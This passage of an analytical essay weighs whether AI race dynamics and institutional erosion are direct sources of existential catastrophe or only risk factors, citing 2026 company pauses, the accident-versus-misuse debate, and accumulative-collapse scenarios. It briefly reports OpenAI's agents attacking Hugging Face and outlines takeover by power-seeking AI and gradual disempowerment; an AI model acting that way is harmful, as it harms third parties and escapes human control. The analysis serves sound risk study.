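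The race model gives this argument some support. When the five teams have an enmity of 1 and don't know any team's capability, including their own, each has a safety level of 0.4. If one team switches to complete safety and the others don't change, its chance of winning falls from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent, but the risk of disaster falls only from 60 per cent to 58 per cent.

Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable AI model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It doesn't promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind or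 ahead, which is when the model predicts the most danger.

The new policy is better evidence of how competition affects a company's promises than of how it affects its actions, since Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, defended the change to Time magazine by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). A company that wanted to continue development for commercial reasons would have the same incentive to point to its rivals.

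The old promise was also less firm than it sounded. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider who had pushed for the change points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free under the new wording to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where none of its commitments applied.

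OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused more work in September after another incident. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the August lull to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same.

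These pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its work while its rivals continue. But OpenAI stopped after something had gone wrong, when carrying on might have harmed its reputation or led to another attack. Preventing an existential catastrophe requires taking precautions before the first serious failure, and competition could still discourage these precautions.

Meanwhile, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for a collective solution. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026) in July, it says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks. Describing this as an option for everyone suggests that the signatories did not expect one employer to provide it alone.

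Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in an essay on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed the idea within nine hours. A company gives up little by endorsing a slowdown, and an endorsement is what one would expect from companies that feel trapped in a race. Each would like the others to slow down, and may be willing to slow down itself if they do.

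The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November is better evidence because the company lost time against its competitors. It postponed pretraining its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

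Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to working on safety and security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued and made up for part of the delay.

If Amodei's description of the race is right, Anthropic probably lacked the kind of lead that would have obliged it to wait under its own policy. It waited anyway, so competition left it more freedom than the February argument implied. Since February, its main rivals had publicly supported a slower pace and may have seemed less likely to exploit a delay.

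Investors did not visibly punish the company either. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reported that the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. The delay may not explain the rise, since a broker recommended the shares and they joined a major index on the same day. UA.News also cites Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor, who argues that slowing down suits the companies financially because each new model costs more than the last. If he is right, the delay is weaker evidence that a company will sacrifice profit for safety.

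The length of the delay matters as much as the fact that it happened. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, but it may be a small part of the time that safety requires. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he adds that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so countries would probably have to coordinate. If he is right, competition prevents any single company from taking most of the precautions it would need. Amodei regards a full stop as neither feasible nor desirable, but he is more optimistic about what careful companies can achieve, so on his view the gap between the time they need and the time competition allows is much smaller. Either way, the evidence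 from 2026 is consistent with competition limiting how long a company can wait more than whether it can wait at all.

Anthropic's participation adds to the pressure on its competitors. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its example pushes competitors towards responsible practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the same example encourages them to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). The benefit of one company's caution therefore depends partly on how its rivals respond, which the race model leaves out.

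Both companies now argue that voluntary restraint is not enough. Amodei wants a law blocking the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. He also proposes that companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve its successors. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails on the same day. OpenAI's leaders proposed an adjustable limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and its researchers want common rules because careful companies would otherwise lose to reckless ones.

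An agreement among the companies to slow down together might be illegal. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, since competition authorities could treat it as a cartel. A government can remove that obstacle by setting common rules. The Trump administration has made a modest start through a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These measures could make it harder for any of them to neglect safety quietly, but they do not set a common pace or cover Chinese developers.

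All of these efforts aim to give companies more time or stronger reasons to prevent theft, misuse and misalignment. They suggest that competition adds to risk by making these problems more likely, and that people in the industry take this effect seriously. They don't test whether competition could still lead to catastrophe if companies prevented all three.

### Competition between systems that work

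In the race model, a completely safe winner removes all the risk because Armstrong and colleagues assume that a successful project at worst disappoints the losers. If successful projects could also lead to catastrophe, competition would not need a separate, direct source of risk to cause one.

Companies could do the same as the countries in the earlier example, which automated their governments for fear of falling behind. Suppose every company has AI systems that do exactly what their owners want. A company that keeps human managers decides more slowly and has to charge more, so it loses customers. Its directors would prefer to keep people in charge, but they hand the decisions to AI to avoid bankruptcy. If this delegation spread through the economy and government until people could never take control back, competition would have caused an existential catastrophe without a direct source.

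Amodei's proposed thresholds might not prevent this, because the systems could meet a high standard of safety and security. Even perfect alignment would not remove the pressure to delegate, and might increase it, because companies have more reason to rely on systems they can trust. But competition explains only why each company would delegate. Owners, voters and governments could still change the rules of that competition, and anyone arguing for a direct effect has to explain why these groups would fail to do so in time.

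## The argument that structure always acts through other causes

An incentive cannot hurt anyone until somebody responds to it, and a weak institution does no damage until somebody takes advantage of its weakness. People who regard structure as only a risk factor can build a general argument on this observation:

1. Any AI catastrophe results from things that people or AI systems do.
2. Every such act is a case of misuse, misalignment or accident.
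3. Structure only changes how likely these acts are.
4. Structure is therefore a risk factor and not a source.

The argument reduces every structural danger to something more familiar. Taken literally, its second step is too strong, because any long chain of events includes harmless acts such as renting a data centre. But reductionists only need to claim that every AI catastrophe would include at least one case of misuse, misalignment or accident without which it would not have happened. This claim covers the whole chain of events, so the argument avoids the mistake of looking only at the last event.

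Reductionists can still regard competition as the largest risk factor. But they think the structural part of the earlier probability split is zero, and would stay zero even if people prevented all misuse, misalignment and accidents.

### Harm that is neither intended nor an accident

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Krueger (2023) argues that neither term describes how an AI catastrophe would probably happen. He expects companies to release dangerous systems recklessly because other people will bear much of the harm. He thinks "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the result, when some of those involved almost certainly did, and "misuse" suggests that someone intended it, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit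 to themselves.

Several readers defended the word "accident". The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to Krueger that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. In Shah's view, the word "structural" excuses people, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that people who think of accidents will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, noted that the official commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame.

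This part of the dispute is about blame, and reductionists can accept any answer to it. Suppose a company knows that its new model has a one in ten chance of containing a dangerous fault, releases it anyway, and the fault causes a disaster. The company was reckless, but engineers could still have prevented the disaster by repairing the fault. Krueger notes that "structural" does not mean "not caused by out-of-control AI". He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, which could be true even if all of that risk involved misaligned systems.

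Known side effects are a more serious problem for the reductive argument. Byrnes wanted a term for cases in which a powerful AI kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on. Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Byrnes later distinguished AI that does what its designers specifically intended from AI that does things they never wanted. He would call any harm from unwanted behaviour an accident, however reckless the designers, but he granted that harm from intended behaviour is not always misuse. His example was a war in which each side's generals tell a highly capable AI to win, even if enemies and civilians die, and the two systems together kill everyone. Byrnes counted this as neither an accident nor misuse, and agreed that the two categories do not cover every case.

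The example is not clear-cut. The generals use AI to kill people on purpose, which is misuse as defined here, even if neither side set out to destroy humanity. Krueger also found it odd to say that the designers intended the outcome. They wanted to win, and their instructions did not cover everything else that might happen.

Climate change, to which Krueger compares AI, is a better example. A coal-fired power station warms the climate even when it works as intended, and its owner is not trying to cause warming. AI could cause harm in the same way. Misuse depends on what people want, while misalignment and accident depend on whether the AI system behaves as intended, so none of the three definitions applies when the system works and nobody wants the harm it contributes to.

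Reductionists could close this gap by widening the definition of an accident. Rob Bensinger, another participant in the discussion, proposed dividing cases by whether the developers intended the bad outcome, a division that covers every case. But climate change would then be an accident, as would any loss of human control that nobody wanted. The wider definition removes the exceptions to the second step but makes the step much less useful, because it no longer supports the conclusion that better engineering and security would prevent every catastrophe.

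### The legal scale

Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intended" meant that the developers sought the outcome or only that they could predict it. Criminal lawyers have separate terms for these two states of mind, which are the top two of the five levels on the legal scale raised in the discussion of *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. The table illustrates each level with a company whose model causes a national blackout.

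| Level | State of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The harm is the aim | The company releases the model in order to cause a blackout |
| Oblique intent | The harm is a known side effect | It wants only the sales, but knows that a blackout will almost certainly follow |
| Recklessness | There is a known chance of harm | It knows that there is a serious risk of a blackout and releases the model anyway |
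| Negligence | The person should have known of the risk | It never checks for a danger that any competent company would have found |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected the person to know | It makes every reasonable check and the blackout still happens |

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) explains how British and American law define most of these levels. A person can intend a result without enjoying it or expecting to succeed. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill, and is guilty of murder if he hits his target. The standard example of oblique intent is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. In England, oblique intent can be enough for a murder conviction. Recklessness, under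 the Model Penal Code on which many American states base their laws, means consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk".

The scale ranks people's states of mind, whereas accident, as defined here, concerns the behaviour of an AI system. This is a problem for a reductionist who might try to repair the argument by counting oblique intent as misuse and everything below it as an accident. English law gives that proposal some support, since it can treat the man with the bomb as a murderer. But a reckless company may be using a system that works perfectly, and calling its conduct an accident would not help an engineer, who would find no fault to fix.

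The scale is also hard to apply to companies that join a race to make it safer. Ashton describes a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause grave injuries but that the child would otherwise die. The legal scholar J. C. Smith argued that people cannot obliquely intend a result if their purpose is to avoid it. A company that sincerely believes it is reducing the risk of catastrophe by staying in the race could make the same argument, even if it foresees that the race may end badly. Its belief may be wrong or convenient, but that would make the company reckless or negligent rather than malicious.

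Bensinger objected to such terms on practical grounds. When a reader suggested "recklessness" as a name for the risk of a misalignment catastrophe, he replied that researchers who do not feel reckless at work would assume the term did not apply to them. He also thought that arguing about developers' psychology would distract people from the properties of the AI itself.

Even the ranking of these states of mind is open to dispute. *Rethinking the Role of Intentional Wrongdoing in Criminal Law* (Antill, 2025) questions whether intended harm deserves more punishment than knowingly creating a risk of the same harm. The ranking matters for deciding whom to blame, but the second step of the reductive argument is about which causes can lead to catastrophe. For that purpose, the scale is useful mainly because it has levels between malice and bad luck, all of which are possible when the technology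 works as intended.

### War without malice or malfunction

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the outbreak of the First World War to show how technology can contribute to a disaster without breaking down or being misused. According to one prominent account, Europe's railway schedules were so interdependent that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. A government that waited to see what its neighbours would do risked facing armies already in position. Many scholars think the war resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. If they are right, the railways helped turn a crisis into a general war.

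Historians and political scientists still disagree about how important the railways were, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. If the governments of 1914 wanted a war, or would have fought one anyway, the train schedules explain little. The example therefore shows how working technology could lead to war, but is weaker evidence that it has.

AI that made nuclear submarines easy to find could put governments under similar pressure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state values peace at 0 and being the victim of a surprise attack at −100. If neither side can find the other's submarines, striking first is almost as bad as being attacked, say −95, because the enemy will hit back. The state should then strike only if it is more than 95 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If both sides can find the submarines, a first strike would destroy much of the enemy's arsenal, so its value might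 rise to −60 and the threshold for striking would fall to 60 per cent. Each side also knows that the other has become more willing to strike, which gives it more reason to expect an attack. Neither government's aims have become more aggressive, and the AI has worked as its designers intended.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a similar danger in cyber conflict. Many analysts worry that AI will help attackers more than defenders, which would give states more reason to break into each other's networks first and to escalate quickly in a crisis.

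A reductionist may reply that somebody still has to launch the missiles, and that this is deliberate harm. But it is not misuse of AI, because the fighting need not involve AI. If reductionists widened misuse to include every deliberate attack with any weapon, preventing misuse would include preventing arms races and removing the fear of surprise attack. That is the structural work they wanted to distinguish from dealing with direct sources.

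A better response is to add other established sources of catastrophe, such as nuclear weapons, to the list. The railway and submarine examples don't refute this version of the argument, though gradual disempowerment might.

### Whether a source can act through something else

Even if the reductionists' longer list is complete, the fact that structure acts through items on that list does not show that structure is only a risk factor, because those items act through other things too. A person who wants to kill millions needs a weapon and a way to obtain it, and his malice only changes how likely somebody is to use that weapon. By the reductionists' reasoning, misuse would then be a risk factor and the weapon would be the source.

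Misalignment also acts through other causes. A misaligned system on an isolated computer harms nobody unless it can persuade someone to help it. If it gets out, it has to act through money, machines or people. If acting through something else disqualified a cause as a source of catastrophe, it would disqualify misuse and misalignment as well as structure.

Reductionists therefore need a reason to stop at misuse and misalignment instead of going further along the causal chain. They might say that people and AI systems have goals, which start a chain of events in a way that incentives cannot. But goals also have causes. A manager may want to release a model early only because a competitor is about to release one, and developers may have given a system the wrong goal because they were in a hurry.

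A more promising reason is that structure makes no further difference once the direct sources (misuse, misalignment and accidents) are held fixed. But this is an empirical claim, and it does not follow from the fact that structure acts through people. If competition led well-meaning managers to hand over decisions to AI systems that work properly, structure would be acting through people but not through any of the direct sources. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the list of direct sources is complete.

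### Causes that outlast their mechanisms

Some causes always act through other causes, yet keep producing harm after people have dealt with the ones they first acted through. Link and Phelan (1995), in *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*, give the example of low socioeconomic status, meaning a lack of income, education and social standing. Nineteenth-century doctors attributed poor people's worse health to their terrible housing, sanitation and working conditions. Over the following century, public health programmes and medical advances greatly reduced diseases such as typhoid, diphtheria and tuberculosis.

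In 1964 the sociologist Charles Kadushin claimed that lower-class Americans were no longer more likely to fall ill. This seemed to follow because most of the causes linking poverty to disease had gone. Later studies showed that he was wrong: the gap had persisted or even grown, and low status went with higher death rates in all 14 major categories of cause of death.

New links had replaced the old ones. Before the 1960s, there was no evidence that poorer people smoked more. As knowledge of the dangers spread, better-off people became more likely to quit, and a difference emerged. Diet and exercise became more important too. Link and Phelan call low status a fundamental cause because it determines access to money, knowledge, power, prestige and social connections. People can use these resources against whatever threatens their health at the time, so those who have the most tend to avoid each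 new danger first.

A *fundamental* cause, in this sense, involves access to resources that people can use in many situations, and it affects several diseases through several risk factors. It also requires that new diseases, risks, knowledge or treatments keep appearing. Link and Phelan accept that without these changes, blocking each link between poverty and disease would correspondingly reduce the effect of poverty, and Kadushin would have been right.

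Competition between AI developers could work in a similar way. Suppose regulators make every company test its models for three months. Companies may then compete by giving the models more autonomy or by connecting them to more critical systems. If regulators restrict both, companies may spend less on protecting the models from theft. Because AI changes so quickly, companies will probably keep finding new ways to gain an advantage by taking risks. Safety planners who assume that the present list of dangerous shortcuts is complete may repeat Kadushin's mistake.

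The comparison is weaker in other respects. Link and Phelan had decades of data on the health of millions of people, while the history of competition over advanced AI is short. Their theory is also mainly about who falls ill. Sanitation and vaccines saved many poor people's lives even though the health gap between rich and poor remained, and Link and Phelan agree that work on particular risk factors can improve public health. With an existential catastrophe, the total risk matters more than its distribution. Closing dangerous shortcuts one by one could reduce that total substantially, even if competition always led to new ones.

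A later account of the theory, *Social conditions as fundamental causes of health inequalities* (2010), adds that resources protect health through whatever mechanisms matter at the time. This implies that status should matter less for diseases that nobody knows how to prevent or treat. Something similar may be true of AI. If aligning a very capable system were so difficult that no amount of time and money would help, a company that took its time would fail just as a hurried one would. Competition would then have little effect on whether the system was misaligned, although it could still affect whether anyone built it.

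Fundamental causes do not refute the reductive argument. Poverty kills through infections, heart disease and other conditions, and its effect is still mediated even when the mediators change. But the theory casts doubt on leaving structure alone and dealing with each direct source as it appears, which reductionists might otherwise favour. Blocking only the sources people currently know about might not work, although blocking every direct source at once would if the reductionists' list is complete.

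### Grading curves and avalanches

Philosophers of social science have another reason to give structure a larger role, because it sometimes provides the best explanation of an event. In *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, Haslanger (2015) discusses an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance that a class of 50 will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A. She got it because she wrote the best exam in a class where only one student could get an A. This explanation is more accurate than saying that her exam was good, because if ten students had written equally good exams, nine would still have missed out.

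The grading rule limits which outcomes are possible, so nobody can explain Mary's grade properly by looking only at Mary. Haslanger also thinks structural explanations are more stable, because they remain true when the details change. If Mary had been ill on exam day, for example, somebody else would have got the A.

Similarly, suppose that only the first company to release a new type of AI system will survive, and that any company that tests carefully will be too late. One company releases an untested system, and journalists report that its chief executive was unusually careless. They may be right, but a careful executive would have lost the race to someone else. Explaining why a careless company won therefore requires looking at the rules of the competition.

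The philosopher Lauren Ross argues that social structures can explain outcomes because they act as causal constraints, and that a constraint is itself a causal factor. On her view, it would be wrong to object that the rules only explain what happened and that the carelessness caused it. This seems right in the case of the companies. If a government changed the rules so that slower companies could survive, untested releases would become less common, as one would expect if the rules were a cause.

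The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished between a triggering cause, which makes a process happen now, and a structuring cause, which makes it that process rather than another. A hiker who steps on unstable snow can trigger an avalanche, but the steep slope is a structuring cause, because the same step would have no effect on level ground. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the avalanche.

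A calculation shows why. Suppose 200 hikers cross a slope one after another, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of setting off an avalanche if nobody has done so already. The chance that one of them does is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63.3%

Persuading one hiker to stay at home reduces the chance of a disaster only to 63.1 per cent, while choosing a gentler route that halves the danger for each hiker reduces it to 39.4 per cent. Each hiker may be behaving reasonably, since a risk of one in 200 might be worth taking for a good enough reason, even though the group is more likely than not to cause a disaster. Ashton makes a related point about automated systems, where repetition can turn a tiny chance of harm into a large one.

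A reductionist can still describe the avalanche without changing the argument, because each avalanche in the calculation needs a hiker. If all 200 stayed at home, there would be none. On a real slope, heavy snowfall can cause an avalanche with nobody there. People who regard structure as a source need to show that AI can similarly produce a catastrophe without a direct source. A steep slope is a good reason to expect many triggers to succeed, but it does not settle whether an avalanche can happen without one.

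### Explanation and prevention

Reductionists have a strong reply to these arguments, which is that structure can help explain a catastrophe without being a separate pathway to it. The rules of the competition may best explain why a developer released an untested system, and they may keep causing such releases for decades. But if a fault in the system then causes a catastrophe, the pathway is still an accident. Listing structure as another pathway would count that catastrophe twice.

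Calling structure a source of catastrophe could also make it less clear what people must stop. A security team needs to know that thieves can copy a model's weights, and an engineer needs to know which faults the tests miss. Telling them that the danger comes from competition does not help either of them do their work. Shah's worry about blame also applies, since a company could blame structure for a decision it was free not to make.

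This reply works against any definition of structural catastrophe that includes accidents and misuse with structural causes, but not against a narrower definition that covers only catastrophes with no direct source and no other established source. Under that definition the categories don't overlap, so nothing is counted twice. Looking for misuse or a fault would be useless in these cases, and calling them accidents would make it harder to see what to stop. In the discussion of Krueger's post, David Johnston suspected that solving alignment would deal with accidents but not with structural risk, which would require finding out which actions are dangerous and stopping people from taking them. If an action is dangerous only when nearly everyone takes it, stopping it will usually require a rule that applies to everyone.

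Reductionists are therefore right that structure is not a source in most of the usual examples. The Uber crash required a failure of perception, a nuclear war requires nuclear weapons, and the poverty example requires a disease. Reductionists are also right that a cause can be powerful, persistent and essential to a good explanation even if it acts only through direct sources. But they cannot show by definition alone that structure must always act this way, because AI systems can work as intended and still contribute to harm that nobody wanted. They have to argue that such harm would never become an existential catastrophe, or that people would notice and reverse it in time. Their opponents have to describe a plausible case in which it does become one and people fail to stop it.

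## Institutional erosion: weaker defences or a catastrophe in itself

People can reverse a harmful trend only if they find out about it, agree on a response and make powerful actors comply. They rely on institutions such as newspapers, universities, parliaments and courts to do this. Institutional erosion is the loss of an institution's ability to inform, decide, correct errors or hold power to account. A parliament may keep meeting long after it has begun to erode, for instance if ministers no longer have to answer its questions truthfully.

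Institutional erosion could make another disaster more likely or harder to survive. If nobody trusts the health ministry, people may ignore its advice during a pandemic, and more of them will die. The pandemic is then the source of the deaths, and erosion is a risk factor. But if humanity permanently lost the ability to govern itself, that could be an existential catastrophe even if no pandemic, war or famine followed. For structure to be the source of such a catastrophe, the loss would also have to happen without misuse, misalignment or accident.

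### Weaker defences

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much weak institutions could matter. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a severe shock, such as a pandemic or a long power cut across several countries. A society with healthy institutions fails to recover from one shock in 1,000, and a society with eroded institutions fails to recover from one in 100. The chance of an unrecoverable collapse within a century is then

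healthy institutions: 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.0%

eroded institutions: 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Erosion makes collapse almost ten times as likely without causing a single extra shock. If there were no shocks, both figures would be zero.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways present-day AI could weaken a society's defences. Social media companies use AI to choose content that keeps people's attention, often by making them angry. Voters become more polarised, their representatives become less willing to compromise, and legislatures find it harder to pass laws on pandemics or climate change. Convincing fakes also let politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fabrications, an effect known as the "liar's dividend". In these cases the final harm comes from a danger that researchers had already identified, so the term "risk factor" in the paper's title fits well.

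It fits their discussion of surveillance less well. Police departments and governments in every major region have adopted AI surveillance, and more than 2,000 American police departments had partnerships with Amazon's Ring doorbell business. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen write that if such technology led to a stable, Orwellian regime, this would itself be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. Their diagram of causes therefore places repressive regimes among the existential risks, next to nuclear war and pandemics. They also mention scholars who consider the corruption of public information an existential risk in itself, because truth might lose its meaning.

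So their paper supports both claims about erosion, despite its title. But a government that watches its citizens to repress them is misusing AI, so such a regime would not show that structural risk is a source of catastrophe.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively judge that AI's effect on relations between states and citizens matters less than its effect on relations between states. Tension between states contributes to five of the six risks in their diagram, whereas surveillance contributes only to repressive regimes. Counting links this way makes sense for risk factors, but it can undervalue a source of catastrophe, because a direct route counts as one link however likely it is. They acknowledge that the result depends on the size of each effect, which they do not estimate.

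### Slow build-up and sudden collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive catastrophes with accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is a superintelligent system that takes control of the world's factories and power supplies to make as many paperclips as possible. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

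Her account of the slow route draws on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, such as a fault in a trading program. It spreads through connections, as when one bank's losses hurt its lenders, and grows when reactions reinforce each other, as when falling prices trigger more automatic selling. Past some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. Each round of damage also leaves society less able to absorb the next.

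The contrast is about how fast a catastrophe happens and how many causes it has, so it does not settle whether structure is a source. Thousands of small frauds could slowly ruin a banking system, even though each was a case of misuse. A race between companies could also contribute to a decisive catastrophe by leading one of them to rush out a misaligned system.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the slow route with a scenario she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040, when AI manages much of daily life. MISTER is an acronym for the harms in the table. The classification in the last column is based on the definitions of the direct sources given earlier and is not Kasirzadeh's own.

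| Harm | What has happened by 2040 | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Personalised propaganda and fabricated recordings make rational public debate nearly impossible | Mostly misuse |
| Insecurity | Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories design deadlier pathogens | Misuse, which insecure devices make easier |
| Surveillance and loss of trust | Democracies monitor citizens much as autocracies do, and people censor themselves | Misuse where governments target critics, otherwise structural |
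| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of wealth | Mostly structural |
| Rights infringement | Companies and governments collect personal data constantly, and AI profiling singles people out unfairly | Partly misuse, partly structural |

The collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, already unstable financial markets crash, and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people are too divided to restore order together. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks then start to fail, adding accidental harm to the harm from deliberate misuse. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

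The blackouts, the failure of essential services and the wars do the final damage. Erosion matters because it turns an attack that a healthy society might have survived into the end of civilisation. The attack is misuse, so the scenario fails the pathway test.

The result of the blocking test is less clear. Preventing every direct source would rule out the cyberattack, the propaganda and the spying on critics. The scenario's mass unemployment, extreme inequality and division of the world economy into American and Chinese blocs would remain. Kasirzadeh's general hypothesis requires only some triggering event, so a solar storm that damaged power grids could replace the cyberattack. If economic upheaval had left society so fragile that an otherwise survivable storm destroyed it, there would be a good case for calling structure the source.

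The scenario cannot show whether economic upheaval alone would be enough to cause the collapse, because all five harms contribute to it. Kasirzadeh offers it as a thought experiment and proposes investigating the idea with computer simulations. She sees no inherent reason to consider an accumulative catastrophe less plausible than a decisive one. Even if she is right, both could still be unlikely, and her scenario requires many things to go wrong without anyone repairing them in between.

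### Catastrophe without a collapse

A society might also lose its future without collapsing. The philosopher Adam Bales's *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) presents a related model that allows for this. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. The model consists of three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact to make the total much worse than their sum, and the result will "cause or constitute" an existential catastrophe. "Constitute" covers cases in which the damaged society is itself the catastrophe.

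He starts from fairly cautious assumptions. No single country or company dominates the world at first, change is slow enough for people to follow with the help of AI tools, and nobody builds an AI agent with unlimited ambitions. He considers familiar harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth.

Institutional erosion would make these harms interact, because each one leaves society less able to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which makes it harder for a state to act. Frequent emergencies use up money and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people can buy protection from many of the harms, so the people with the most influence have less reason to do anything about them. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

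Bales describes three routes from there to existential catastrophe. One is a takeover by power-seeking AI systems, which would be easier in a society that could not recognise the danger or organise a defence. Here, erosion is a risk factor for a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Another is systemic control loss, in which competition leads groups to hand most important decisions to AI. This route closely resembles gradual disempowerment.

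The third route is extreme concentration of power, which may or may not have a direct source. An autocrat who crushes opposition with autonomous weapons is misusing AI. Suppose instead that a few companies have much better AI than everyone else and grow through ordinary, lawful business. They use their profits to extend their lead, while a divided and badly informed legislature fails to pass any law against monopolies. After some decades, these companies make most of the decisions that voters used to make. Nobody set out to end self-government and no system malfunctioned, so this version passes the pathway test.

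It is harder to say whether the result would be an existential catastrophe. Bales argues that a world controlled by monopolies, dictators or a few superpowers would be unlikely to achieve the widespread flourishing that might otherwise have been possible. Someone who thinks life under monopolies could still be good may doubt that humanity would have lost most of its potential. The argument also depends on the concentration of power lasting, which Bales states as a condition but does not try to prove. He aims only to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, and he sets aside possible benefits, such as better defences against cyberattacks.

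Bales starts from many of the same harms as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen but stresses a different outcome. He concentrates on lasting losses of power, which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat as one risk among six. Their main concern is how AI could worsen pandemics, climate change and war, a possibility that Bales mentions only in a footnote. Whether institutional erosion is a source of catastrophe or a risk factor depends less on what AI does to institutions than on what happens to them once they are weakened.

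### What researchers have measured

Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI is already incompatible with healthy institutions because it erodes expertise, cuts short decision-making and isolates people from one another. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as universities, the rule of law and a free press. According to Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they believe the damage comes mostly from AI working as intended, not from misuse. If so, institutions could erode without a direct cause such as misuse or malfunction.

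The legal scholar Andrew Perlman objects that they never say what they are comparing AI with. In an abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he writes that they seem to have ideal institutions in mind, although real ones often work badly and AI might improve some of them. For example, a court with a backlog of several years could become fairer if AI helped it hear cases sooner. His objection also applies to opinion polls. According to a review of both papers in the online journal Jotwell, public trust in institutions has fallen year after year. A further fall since chatbots arrived would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

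Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects many people had predicted. Traditional influences, including politicians' willingness to lie, mattered more. *Don't Panic (Yet)* attributes the lack of large effects partly to how hard it is to persuade large numbers of people by any method, and to reach them at all when they have so much else to watch and read.

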